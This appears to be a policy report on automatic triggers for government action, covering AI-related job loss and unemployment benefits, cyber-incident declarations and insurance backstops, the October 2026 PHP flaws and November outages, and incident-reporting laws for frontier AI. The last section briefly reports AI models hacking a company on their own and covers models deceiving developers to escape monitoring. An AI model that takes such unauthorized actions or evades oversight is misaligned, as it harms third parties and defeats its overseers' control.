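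Nobody would have to declare an emergency, and the government could test the payment system while the sums were small. However, labour's share can fall because profits grow faster than wages, even when few people have lost their jobs. The payment would also go to everyone, so a displaced worker would get no more than a surgeon whose income had risen. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has also proposed a cash payment, called the AI Dividend.

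### Help that needs no national trigger

A government can also insure workers individually, as the economist Litan proposes in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Help would depend on the worker's own loss rather than on a set level of unemployment, so a customer-service agent could get help while national unemployment was still 4%.

Anthropic's first tier includes wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference for a limited time when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If a scheme covered half the gap, someone who went from earning $1,200 a week to $800 would receive $200 a week. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. It describes the results from Canada and Germany as less encouraging.

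Several research groups want Congress to strengthen permanent support now. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for a better safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* says uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today. A delayed or badly chosen trigger can't hold up permanent measures, and they would be useful even if AI caused few layoffs.

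The drawback is that taxpayers also bear the full cost in good years. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting to fears of job loss could waste resources and that preparing too little could leave workers without support. It therefore recommends strengthening systems such as unemployment insurance and designing labour policies that governments can scale with AI's effects. A trigger is one way to scale them.

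Wage insurance also can't replace longer benefits in a severe slump, because it pays nothing until a person finds a new job. Most people will find one before their regular benefits run out when unemployment is 4%, but at 10% many won't, and they would need extended benefits until they do.

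## Would a trigger detect job losses caused by AI?

A sudden wave of AI layoffs would raise the unemployment rate enough to trigger most plans tied to it. A slow loss of jobs might not, particularly if many of those affected stopped looking for work. So far the clearest change in the jobs most exposed to AI is that employers are hiring fewer young people, which hardly affects the unemployment rate or the number of benefit claims.

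### What the unemployment rate leaves out

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force includes only people who are working or have recently looked for work. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI counts as unemployed while she searches for another, but if she gives up, she leaves the labour force and the rate falls. A graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring isn't counted as unemployed either. A designer whose hours fall from 40 a week to 20 still counts as employed, as does a translator who accepts lower pay to keep his job.

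The unemployment rate can therefore fall while employers are cutting jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that this happened in November because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Hourly pay had risen 3% over the year and prices 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less. AI may have played no part in either change, but its effects could look the same.

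Whether a trigger starts can depend on how many people stop looking for work. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI affects 3 million workers at any given time, out of a labour force of about 170 million. Suppose unemployment is 4.5% beforehand, so 7.65 million people are already looking for work, and another 3 million then lose their jobs.

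| What the 3 million do | Unemployed | Labour force | Unemployment rate | Yearly rise if spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep searching | 10.65 million | 170 million | 6.3% | 0.6 points |
| Half stop searching | 9.15 million | 168.5 million | 5.4% | 0.3 points |
| All stop searching | 7.65 million | 167 million | 4.6% | 0.03 points |

If half of the workers who lose their jobs stop looking for work, the unemployment rate ends up just under a 5.5% threshold like the one in Senator Schatz's planned bill. It would reach 5.5% if about 125,000 more of them kept looking. That difference is smaller than the survey's margin of error, so sampling error could determine whether the help arrived.

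The Sahm rule could also miss a slow loss of jobs. It compares the unemployment rate only with rates from the previous 12 months, so a steady rise of less than half a percentage point a year never triggers it. If the jobs disappeared over three years, the rule would trigger after about a year if everyone who lost a job kept looking for work, and not at all if half of them stopped. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario, the losses build up even more slowly, over a decade.

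A trigger could instead use the share of adults who have a job. In a population of about 275 million adults, that share would fall from 59.0% to 57.9% in all three cases. But the share also falls as the population ages and more people retire. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would exclude most retirees, but also most new graduates, so a government would need a separate figure for people in their early twenties.

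Neither measure would detect shorter hours. The average private-sector employee works 34.4 hours a week, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes official figures. Cutting every worker's week by 40 minutes would remove about as much paid work as eliminating 3 million jobs, but unemployment would stay at 4.5%.

Unemployment can also rise for harmless reasons. Employ America's *It Wasn't a Recession* (2026) points out that it rose by a percentage point between the third quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025 without a recession. One reason was that more people aged 30 to 64 had joined the labour force. The real weakness in the job market was mostly among people aged 16 to 29, and a single national rate mixes the two groups.

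### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence on AI and young workers comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest.

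Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. About half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer people. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across the whole economy.

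Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in Census Bureau data that match employees with their employers. In the industries most exposed to AI, employment of early-career workers fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped.

Establishing that AI was the cause is harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Tucker estimates that interest rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, the economist Martha Gimbel objects that the drop began as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before companies had worked out how to use it. Tucker also found that hiring fell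 immediately, which gives her objection some support. But the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so a shock from 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to explain all of it.

Other researchers doubt that AI has had much effect on jobs yet. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to explain the weak job market for young graduates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* describes a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records. They found that adopting AI had no effect on earnings or hours. However, the study covered only people with jobs, so it can't rule out that AI reduced hiring.

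The fall in youth employment has had little effect on the unemployment rate because, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, the fall came mainly from fewer people moving straight from outside the labour force into a job. Layoffs played a smaller part. A student who once would have gone directly into a junior post might now stay in education and never count as unemployed.

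An unemployment trigger would react slowly if AI kept affecting jobs in this way, but that is not yet a strong argument for emergency measures. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that total employment in highly exposed occupations still grew by 0.1% in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed ones.

### Why benefit claims stayed flat

The basic trigger for Extended Benefits uses the number of people claiming regular benefits, which misses even more job losses than the unemployment rate does. NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) found that the number of unemployed Americans rose by nearly 700,000, to 7.57 million, between January 2025 and February 2026. About 1.85 million people were collecting state benefits by then, the same as a year earlier. In Florida, unemployment rose from 3.4% to 4.3% during 2025, yet the number of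 recipients fell by 12.8%.

The National Employment Law Project (NELP) blames the unemployment insurance system as much as the state of the economy. Florida pays benefits for only 12 weeks, for example, and some states exclude part-time workers. But layoffs have also been low. *What Unemployment Insurance Claims Can — and Cannot — Tell Us* (Macaluso, 2026) shows that the number of people on benefits fell by 149,000 between August 2025 and June 2026, almost entirely because fewer people started receiving them. People already on benefits were not leaving any faster. About 11.7% left each week in the first half of 2026, compared with 15.2% in 2022.

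Many of those who stopped claiming benefits had not found work. The share who stopped because their benefits had run out rose from 3.3% in 2022 to 7.3% in the year to June 2026. In the five states that end benefits after 12 weeks, it was nearly half. These people drop out of the claims figures while they are still looking for a job, so the figures become less reliable as unemployment lasts longer. Macaluso estimates that only a quarter to a third of unemployed people draw benefits.

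A trigger based on benefit claims would work reasonably well if a large employer suddenly dismissed thousands of people who qualified for benefits, but it would be nearly useless if employers simply stopped filling junior posts.

### Proving that AI took a job

Aid reserved for people displaced by AI, such as the Transition Wages in Senator Wyden's bill, depends on knowing why each person lost their job.

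Dynan and colleagues expect it to be especially hard to separate AI from other causes of job losses because AI affects so much of the economy. Suppose an insurer installs an AI system, loses its biggest client and closes an office of 200 people, all within a month. Even its managers may not know how many of the 200 would have kept their jobs without AI. Another company might never use AI and still lay people off because a rival's AI system had taken its customers. If a company hires fewer graduates because of AI, there are no dismissals to investigate.

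The United States has long experience with aid that depends on why people lost their jobs. In 1962, Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to give income support and training to people who lost their jobs because of imports. To qualify, they had to show that increased imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in roughly the first six years.

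Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials approved 81% of applications in 1980. The Reagan administration was stricter and approved less than 15% over the next two years. Workers who qualified often waited months or years for help.

The programme also reached few of the people it was meant for. As many as 2 million Americans lost jobs to Chinese imports in the early to mid-2000s, but between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, including those affected by imports from other countries. Fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

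The programme's help may have been better than its reputation. A 2012 study for the Department of Labor estimated a net loss to society of about $54,000 per participant, but it followed people for only four years, during the Great Recession. The economist Benjamin Hyman later used 20 years of data and found that workers who retrained through the programme earned $50,000 more over ten years. He compared applicants assigned to lenient investigators with applicants assigned to strict ones. This method worked only because investigators looking at the same industry often reached different decisions. Officials judging the role of AI would probably be no more consistent.

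Gimbel prefers to repair unemployment insurance, which helps people who lose their jobs whatever the cause. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," she writes. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* similarly criticizes OpenAI for proposing help for workers in particular industries. Equitable Growth argues that it would be perverse to give a well-paid professional displaced by AI far more support than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

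Aid given regardless of why people lost their jobs costs more, since it also goes to people in thriving occupations who would soon have found another job. Dynan and colleagues cite one estimate that people who lose their jobs to new technology tend to lose more earnings in the long run than other laid-off workers, so there is a case for giving them extra help.

As a compromise, Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting wage insurance to people who lost their jobs in a mass layoff, worked in a shrinking occupation or had to take a large pay cut in their next job. Officials could check all of these without deciding what caused them. They should judge whether an occupation is shrinking from observed declines, not forecasts, because predictions about particular jobs can be badly wrong. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, but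 Gimbel notes that the job is now more popular than ever.

### A temporary shock or a lasting one?

Even a trigger that detected the job losses in time could set off the wrong response. Dynan and colleagues compare a future where new jobs replace the old ones with one where there are permanently too few jobs.

| | New jobs emerge | Permanent shortage of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the number of workers | 2% | 6% |
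| Unemployment rate | Up 1 point over a decade | Up 2 points over three decades |
| Share of people in the labour force | Down 1 point | Down 4 points |
| Who gets the extra income from AI | The richest fifth, through pay and profits | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |
| Possible responses | Better unemployment benefits, wage insurance, training | Also public jobs, earlier retirement, a basic income and public ownership of shares |

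The permanent shortage is three times as large, but unemployment rises only twice as much because most of the people affected leave the labour force. If unemployment started at 4.5%, it would be 6.5% after 30 years. Several of the plans in Congress would class that as a moderate downturn.

The two situations need different responses because unemployment benefits and training are meant to help people find their next job. When there are vacancies, very long benefits can do harm by making people's search less urgent. That matters much less when there are too few jobs for everyone, and people then need an income that doesn't depend on finding work. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, likewise argues that sweeping displacement would require more than unemployment insurance.

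Treating a temporary shock as permanent would be expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a basic income of $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest.

A shock can also harm the people it hits long after the economy has recovered. When telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, later generations went into other kinds of work. Ten years later, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Total employment could recover fully while these people still needed help, so a trigger that ended their support when unemployment fell would end it too soon.

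No early statistic can reliably show which kind of shock has begun. Legislators could wait until the kind of shock was clear and then design a response to fit it, but much of the debate over Chinese imports took place after the damage had become entrenched. Waiting could also make some measures politically impossible if the owners of AI companies became much richer and more powerful in the meantime.

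Dynan and colleagues therefore consider starting some programmes on a small scale now, or attaching different triggers to different measures. Help with finding new work could begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, and public purchases of company shares could begin if capital's share of national income passed a set threshold. The second trigger might detect a lasting change that doesn't show up in the unemployment rate. They think the cost of a false alarm might not be large, but they don't estimate it.

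### Can the statistics bear the weight?

All of these triggers need timely figures. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not carry out its household survey for October, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month. A three-month average that includes October can use only two months of data. A law could specify what happens when a figure is missing, for example that benefits continue until the next one is published.

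Early figures can also be wrong. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the November release removed 78,000 jobs from the totals for September and October. According to Money Tracker Daily, September's gain shrank from 60,000 to 3,000. A trigger based on monthly job growth could easily start or stop because of a number that changed a few weeks later. The unemployment rate comes from a different survey and is usually revised only slightly. With either measure, the simplest rule is to act on the first published figure and let people keep the money if that figure is later revised.

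Political pressure on the statistics is harder to plan for. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. A trigger would give a government another reason to care about the unemployment rate, because a change of a tenth of a percentage point could release billions of dollars. Using an established measure gives some protection, since many economists know how the bureau calculates the rate and would notice an unexplained change, whereas fewer people would be watching a new AI index.

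Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in late 2025 that large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. These reports would show where managers thought AI was replacing people. But a company might blame AI for cuts it was making anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to escape criticism. If the reports also decided who paid a tax or received aid, companies would have even more reason to distort them. The reports would also have to cover hiring, where researchers have found the main change so far.

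Payroll data avoid some of these problems because they record whom companies employ, regardless of the reasons managers give. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month, broken down by age and exposure to AI. These figures would give officials a good early warning but are a weak basis for a legal trigger. When the researchers improved their data processing, the raw patterns stayed much the same, but the estimates that account for each company's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. A law tied to one of those estimates could start or stop payments because university researchers changed their method.

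## Should the response to a major cyber incident be automatic?

Parts of the response to a major cyber incident could start automatically, including deadlines for repairing software and cash advances for organizations whose income suddenly stops. The decision that an attack is under way is much harder to automate, because it may take days to learn the cause or severity. American law leaves that decision to officials, and two episodes in autumn 2026 suggest that a simple trigger would have done worse.

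### The power to declare a significant incident

In November 2021 Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a standing authority for cyber emergencies. Under *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the part of the U.S. Code that contains it, the Secretary may declare a *significant incident* after consulting the National Cyber Director, a White House adviser. The Secretary must make two findings:

- An incident has happened, or is likely to happen imminently, that harms or is likely to harm national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.
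- The government's other resources are probably not enough to deal with it.

Neither finding depends on a numerical threshold. The Secretary can act on a forecast, as a governor can before a hurricane arrives, and doesn't have to know who caused the incident. The notice to Congress must identify the perpetrator only "if known".

After a declaration, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the technical help that federal agencies give victims, and can draw on a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. *Title 6—Domestic Security* lets the fund help both public bodies and private companies by paying to hunt intruders, analyse malicious software, replace equipment and hire technicians. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-257* describes the technical assistance as voluntary, so a company can refuse it.

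A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it. The Secretary must publish it within 72 hours, without naming any affected company, and report to Congress within 180 days on how the money was used and whether it helped.

Some of these rules could slow the response. The Secretary can't delegate the decision, and it may be hard to show on the first day of an attack that existing resources will run out. But the Secretary can shorten the delivery lag by signing standby contracts with private incident responders before an incident, and CISA can carry on its ordinary work without a declaration.

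The fund is small. *Title 6—Domestic Security* authorizes $20 million a year from fiscal year 2022 to 30 September 2028, or $140 million in all, although Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* (2024) calls it a $100 million fund. The fund could pay to send experts to a few dozen victims but not to replace lost income. The Secretary's power expires on 15 November 2028, about six weeks after the fund's money does, so the fund could not support a declaration made in October 2028 unless Congress acted first.

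Congress could add a numerical trigger, but it would have to decide what to count. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes two ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. In July 2021, attackers used tools from the software company Kaseya to reach about 1,500 organizations. Two months earlier, an attack on a single company, Colonial Pipeline, had led to gasoline shortages in the southeastern United States. A trigger set at 1,000 victims would have started a response to the Kaseya attack but not to the Colonial Pipeline attack.

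Colonial's shortage also shows the harm an automatic shut-off can do. The attackers were in the company's office network, and Colonial disconnected some of its industrial controls as a precaution, which stopped the whole pipeline. The shutdown may have prevented something worse, but a law requiring every infrastructure company to disconnect at the first sign of ransomware would cause similar shortages even when the attackers couldn't reach the controls.

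### Why insurers avoid the largest attacks

Most victims of an ordinary cyberattack don't need government help, because insurance can cover the cost of restoring data, paying a ransom or losing business. But insurance works badly when one attack hits many of an insurer's customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the attacks are independent, about 100 companies claim each year and the total rarely exceeds $130 million. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same software, and a single flaw could disable them all. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but an insurer with $500 million in reserve would almost certainly survive the first and go bankrupt in the second.

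Insurers have therefore limited what they cover. GAO reports that insurers cut the most they would pay on a policy from $10 million to about $5 million in the second quarter of 2021. Some exclude losses from power or telecommunications failures outside the customer's control. Policies also generally exclude acts of war.

The United States already has a government backstop for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism, so in 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares insured losses above set amounts. The program applies only if the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies that an act of terrorism took place, so even very large losses don't trigger it automatically. According to GAO, the Treasury didn't certify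 any act of terrorism in the program's first two decades.

A cyberattack might not qualify in any case. To count as terrorism, it must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and many cyberattacks only destroy data or stop people working. Certification would also only help companies that had bought terrorism cover, as 56% of customers with eligible cyber policies had in 2020.

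An attack by a foreign state could fall outside both kinds of protection. In 2017 Russian military intelligence spread the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian tax program, causing about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Insurers argued that their war exclusion applied, but an appeals court disagreed in May 2023 because the exclusion required military action, according to *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop*, a proposal from Business Executives for National Security. Insurers have since narrowed their policies further. If a company were hit by a similar attack, its insurer might consider it an act of war while the Treasury might not consider it terrorism.

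### A federal backstop and its effect on defences

BENS wants Congress to fill this gap with a pool modelled on Pool Re, which insures British insurers against terrorism losses. American insurers would pay into the pool, and the Treasury would guarantee it against the most damaging attacks. The industry would later repay what the Treasury spent.

A law would set out in advance which events and how much damage the pool covered. An official would then declare that a large enough attack had occurred, without having to reveal who was behind it. This semi-automatic response avoids a delay while intelligence agencies trace the attacker and diplomats argue about naming a government. The official would still have to establish that an attack had happened and how large it was.

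BENS notes that most companies that answered a 2022 federal request for comment supported the general idea. Many were insurers and security firms, which would benefit from it. That year, GAO recommended only that CISA and the Treasury's insurance office assess whether a backstop was needed, and both agreed to do so.

The main objection is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a hospital group has a 5% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $100 million. Better defences would cost $2 million a year and reduce the chance to 2%. The table shows the group's expected yearly cost if the government pays nothing, pays 80% of any loss, or pays 80% only if the group has bought the defences.

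| | No aid | Aid for everyone | Aid only with the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without better defences | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| With better defences | $4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |

Without aid, the group saves $1 million a year by buying defences. Unconditional aid makes going without them $1.4 million cheaper for the group, even though the total cost to the group and the taxpayer is then higher. If the aid depends on having the defences, buying them is cheaper again.

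GAO and BENS both favour such conditions. GAO recommends that any federal scheme include specific security requirements, clear criteria for coverage and dedicated funding to which everyone in the market contributes. BENS would require companies to meet a baseline drawn from the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

Checking such conditions could be difficult. The framework offers guidance without prescribing particular actions, so a company and its insurer could easily disagree about whether the company had followed it. GAO cites research that some insurers ask small businesses as few as four questions about their security, and a backstop that relied on those answers would cover businesses almost regardless of whether they met the conditions.

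Leaving the decision until after an attack doesn't remove moral hazard either. If a company is so important that no government would let it fail, its managers can expect a rescue whether or not a law promises one. In the same way, people who build on a flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example expect the government to build levees. After an attack, it is too late to require better defences. A law passed beforehand can set conditions while companies still have time to meet them, which is the strongest argument for a backstop. But the conditions only work if the government refuses to help companies that ignore them, and that may be hard if one of those companies runs a city's hospitals.

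### Paying for damage whatever the cause

Some insurance could pay out when a measured event occurs, which would avoid both the question of blame and the work of assessing each loss. A policy might pay a shop $2,000 for each day after the first that its card-payment provider was down, whether a hacker or a faulty update was responsible, and the money could arrive within days. But the payment would only roughly match the loss. A café whose customers mostly pay cash would make a profit, while an online shop might get a tenth of what it needed. The condition for payment also has to be met early enough for the money to be useful, whereas the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out too late.

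A government could also make emergency loans automatic. Imagine that ransomware disables a company that processes payments for thousands of hospitals and clinics. They still have to treat patients and pay staff, but they stop receiving money. Under a rule written in advance, the government might lend each of them its average weekly income once the number of processed payments had been down by half for three days, and recover the loan from later payments. Without such a rule, officials would first have to decide who was eligible, how much to lend and how to get it back.

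An improvised scheme could fit the circumstances better. Under the fixed formula, hospitals that had already switched to another processor would get loans they didn't need. The loan could also be too small for a rural clinic with no savings, and a clinic that had opened too recently to have an average income could get nothing. Officials could correct these errors case by case after the first payments had gone out.

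Moral hazard is weak for the hospitals because they don't run the processor's security, though they do choose the processor. It is much stronger for the processor, which could have prevented the attack. An automatic loan is therefore easier to justify for the hospitals. Before lending to the processor, officials would need to find out whether it had neglected its defences and whether its owners could pay for the recovery.

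### Deadlines for fixing software

The US government already sets nearly automatic deadlines for patching software flaws. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them fix less dangerous ones later. It builds on directives from 2019 and 2021.

According to CyberScoop, the time agencies have to fix a flaw depends on how many of four criteria it meets. If it meets all four, they have three days and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. The directive gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting these deadlines. CISA also keeps a "must-patch" list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Officials decide which flaws go on the list, but agencies must then act without a separate decision about each computer system.

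AI was part of the reason for the new directive. Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), cites Google's finding that attackers use AI to study patches this way. Each day between a patch's release and its installation has therefore become more dangerous.

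A needless patch usually takes only some staff time and a restart, so the threshold formula for triggers allows a deadline to start on fairly weak evidence. But AI finds flaws faster, and staff who have to treat every flaw as urgent will test each patch less carefully. The directive addresses this by letting agencies fix the less dangerous flaws later.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 the deadline system faced two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several bugs in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to use them to take over machines in early August 2026. The small group that knew kept the problem secret for about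 ten weeks while developers prepared a fix that changed about 200 files.

The secret began to leak on 20 October. Forum posts gave the flaws a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, but the correct score was 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack. The patches came out on 21 October. That day, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reported that CISA was urging organizations to install them immediately, although the agency had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. But attempts to exploit them had begun on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

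CISA added the flaws to its must-patch list on the evening of 26 October and gave civilian agencies until 29 October to fix them, as Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reported. An automatic response would have started on very different dates depending on its trigger:

| Possible trigger | When it would have started |
|---|---|
| Severity score of 10 | 20 October, because of an incorrect score |
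| Severity score of at least 9 | 20 October on the leaked score, and by 22 October on the correct one |
| CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 26 October |
| Confirmed successful attack | Not by 27 October |

Even the evidence of attacks was hard to interpret. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) took CISA's listing as confirmation that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Greig pointed out that CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation and had declined to say what it had seen. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks had each announced successful attacks and then withdrawn the claim. A law that released money after a "confirmed" attack might have paid out on one of those announcements.

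A severity score would have worked best of the four, provided the threshold was below the maximum. But it measures how much damage a flaw could do and how easily, and many flaws with high scores may never lead to a large attack, so it is a reasonable trigger for patching but a poor one for anything expensive. CISA's officials acted as quickly as a rule based on the score would have required, urging everyone to patch five days before the binding deadline process began.

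The deadline also covered only a small part of the problem, because it applied only to civilian federal agencies. Greig reports that nobody knew how many of their systems used PHP. Of 42 million PHP services on the internet, owners had patched more than 10 million by 27 October. Millions of other websites run versions so old that their owners probably can't update them. Dozens of governments and businesses took their sites offline while they worked on the problem.

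Whittaker credits the secrecy with helping to prevent a wave of hacking, because the largest web hosts received the patches before the public did. An automatic public alarm would have undermined that secrecy. If the discovery in August had triggered a declaration of a significant incident, the Secretary would have had to publish the declaration within 72 hours, about ten weeks before the patches were ready. Even a vague notice could have prompted attackers to look for the flaw.

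It is still hard to tell whether October was a false alarm. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. Whittaker thinks the industry was lucky because the flaws were difficult to exploit, and expects the danger to last as long as so many servers remain unpatched. The absence of a disaster could mean that the threat was small or that the response worked, and anyone setting a trigger from past incidents would have to guess which.

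### The November outages

A month later the visible damage was real but apparently had no attacker behind it. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a series of failures within a week:

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and office software, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which stopped departures nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction |
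| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Some Apple services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage.

A law that automatically declared a cyber emergency after three major disruptions in a week would have taken effect on 16 November, with the trouble at JPMorgan. CISA would have sent experts to look for an attacker who apparently didn't exist, at companies whose engineers were busy repairing their systems. If the law had also required cutting connections between banks to stop an attack from spreading, payments that were only delayed would have been missed.

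The same trigger would have missed a real attack. On 24 November a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system used to collect public information. The breach exposed no classified material and caused no outage that the public could see. Attacks meant to steal information often cause no visible outage, so a count of disruptions can miss them.

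A trigger for practical help would have worked better, because a stranded passenger needs a hotel room whatever stopped the flight. But the nationwide halt to departures lasted just over four hours, and no government payment could have arrived before it ended. The most useful preparation was therefore a backup network or an airline's plan for rebooking passengers.

The NSA's failure may have resulted from October's rush to patch. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems, including the NSA's, unable to restart properly. CISA's deadline didn't cover the NSA, so the automatic rule wasn't to blame. But civilian agencies with only three days to patch run the same risk. For a system that controls air traffic or pays benefits, a safer rule would let a named official postpone the patch for a few days of testing, as long as the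 agency kept the system off the internet until it was patched.

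## Should a failing AI model be stopped automatically?

Governments have made reporting a dangerous AI failure nearly automatic, but they let officials or the developer decide whether to stop the model. One reason is that a needless report only takes staff time, while a needless halt could deprive hospitals and businesses of a system they use every hour.

After a failure, a rule written in advance can require a *report* telling the government what happened, a *restriction* on who may use the model or what they may use it for, or a *halt*, which takes the model out of use altogether. If a hospital used a model to recommend drug doses and write up patients' notes, a halt would end both uses. The hospital could probably manage if a restriction ended only the dose recommendations.

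### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. If the incident poses an imminent threat, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Under the statute, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, the report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

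New York and Illinois have also enacted incident-reporting laws for frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
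| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The duty to report is automatic once an incident qualifies, but the developer usually decides whether it does. The definitions of a qualifying incident are also narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as a death or injury, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. In July 2026 members of Congress cited a recent case in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, without OpenAI intending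 it. A similar break-in that injured nobody might not qualify in California unless the model had also deceived its developer. An early federal draft did not require actual harm, but it left out deception.

Incident reports don't lead to any set response. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. The public can't obtain them through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). State legislators and the governor can see them, but possibly with trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services is due to send the legislature its first annual report on incidents on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A hospital that relies on a model might therefore learn nothing from a report about that model's failure.

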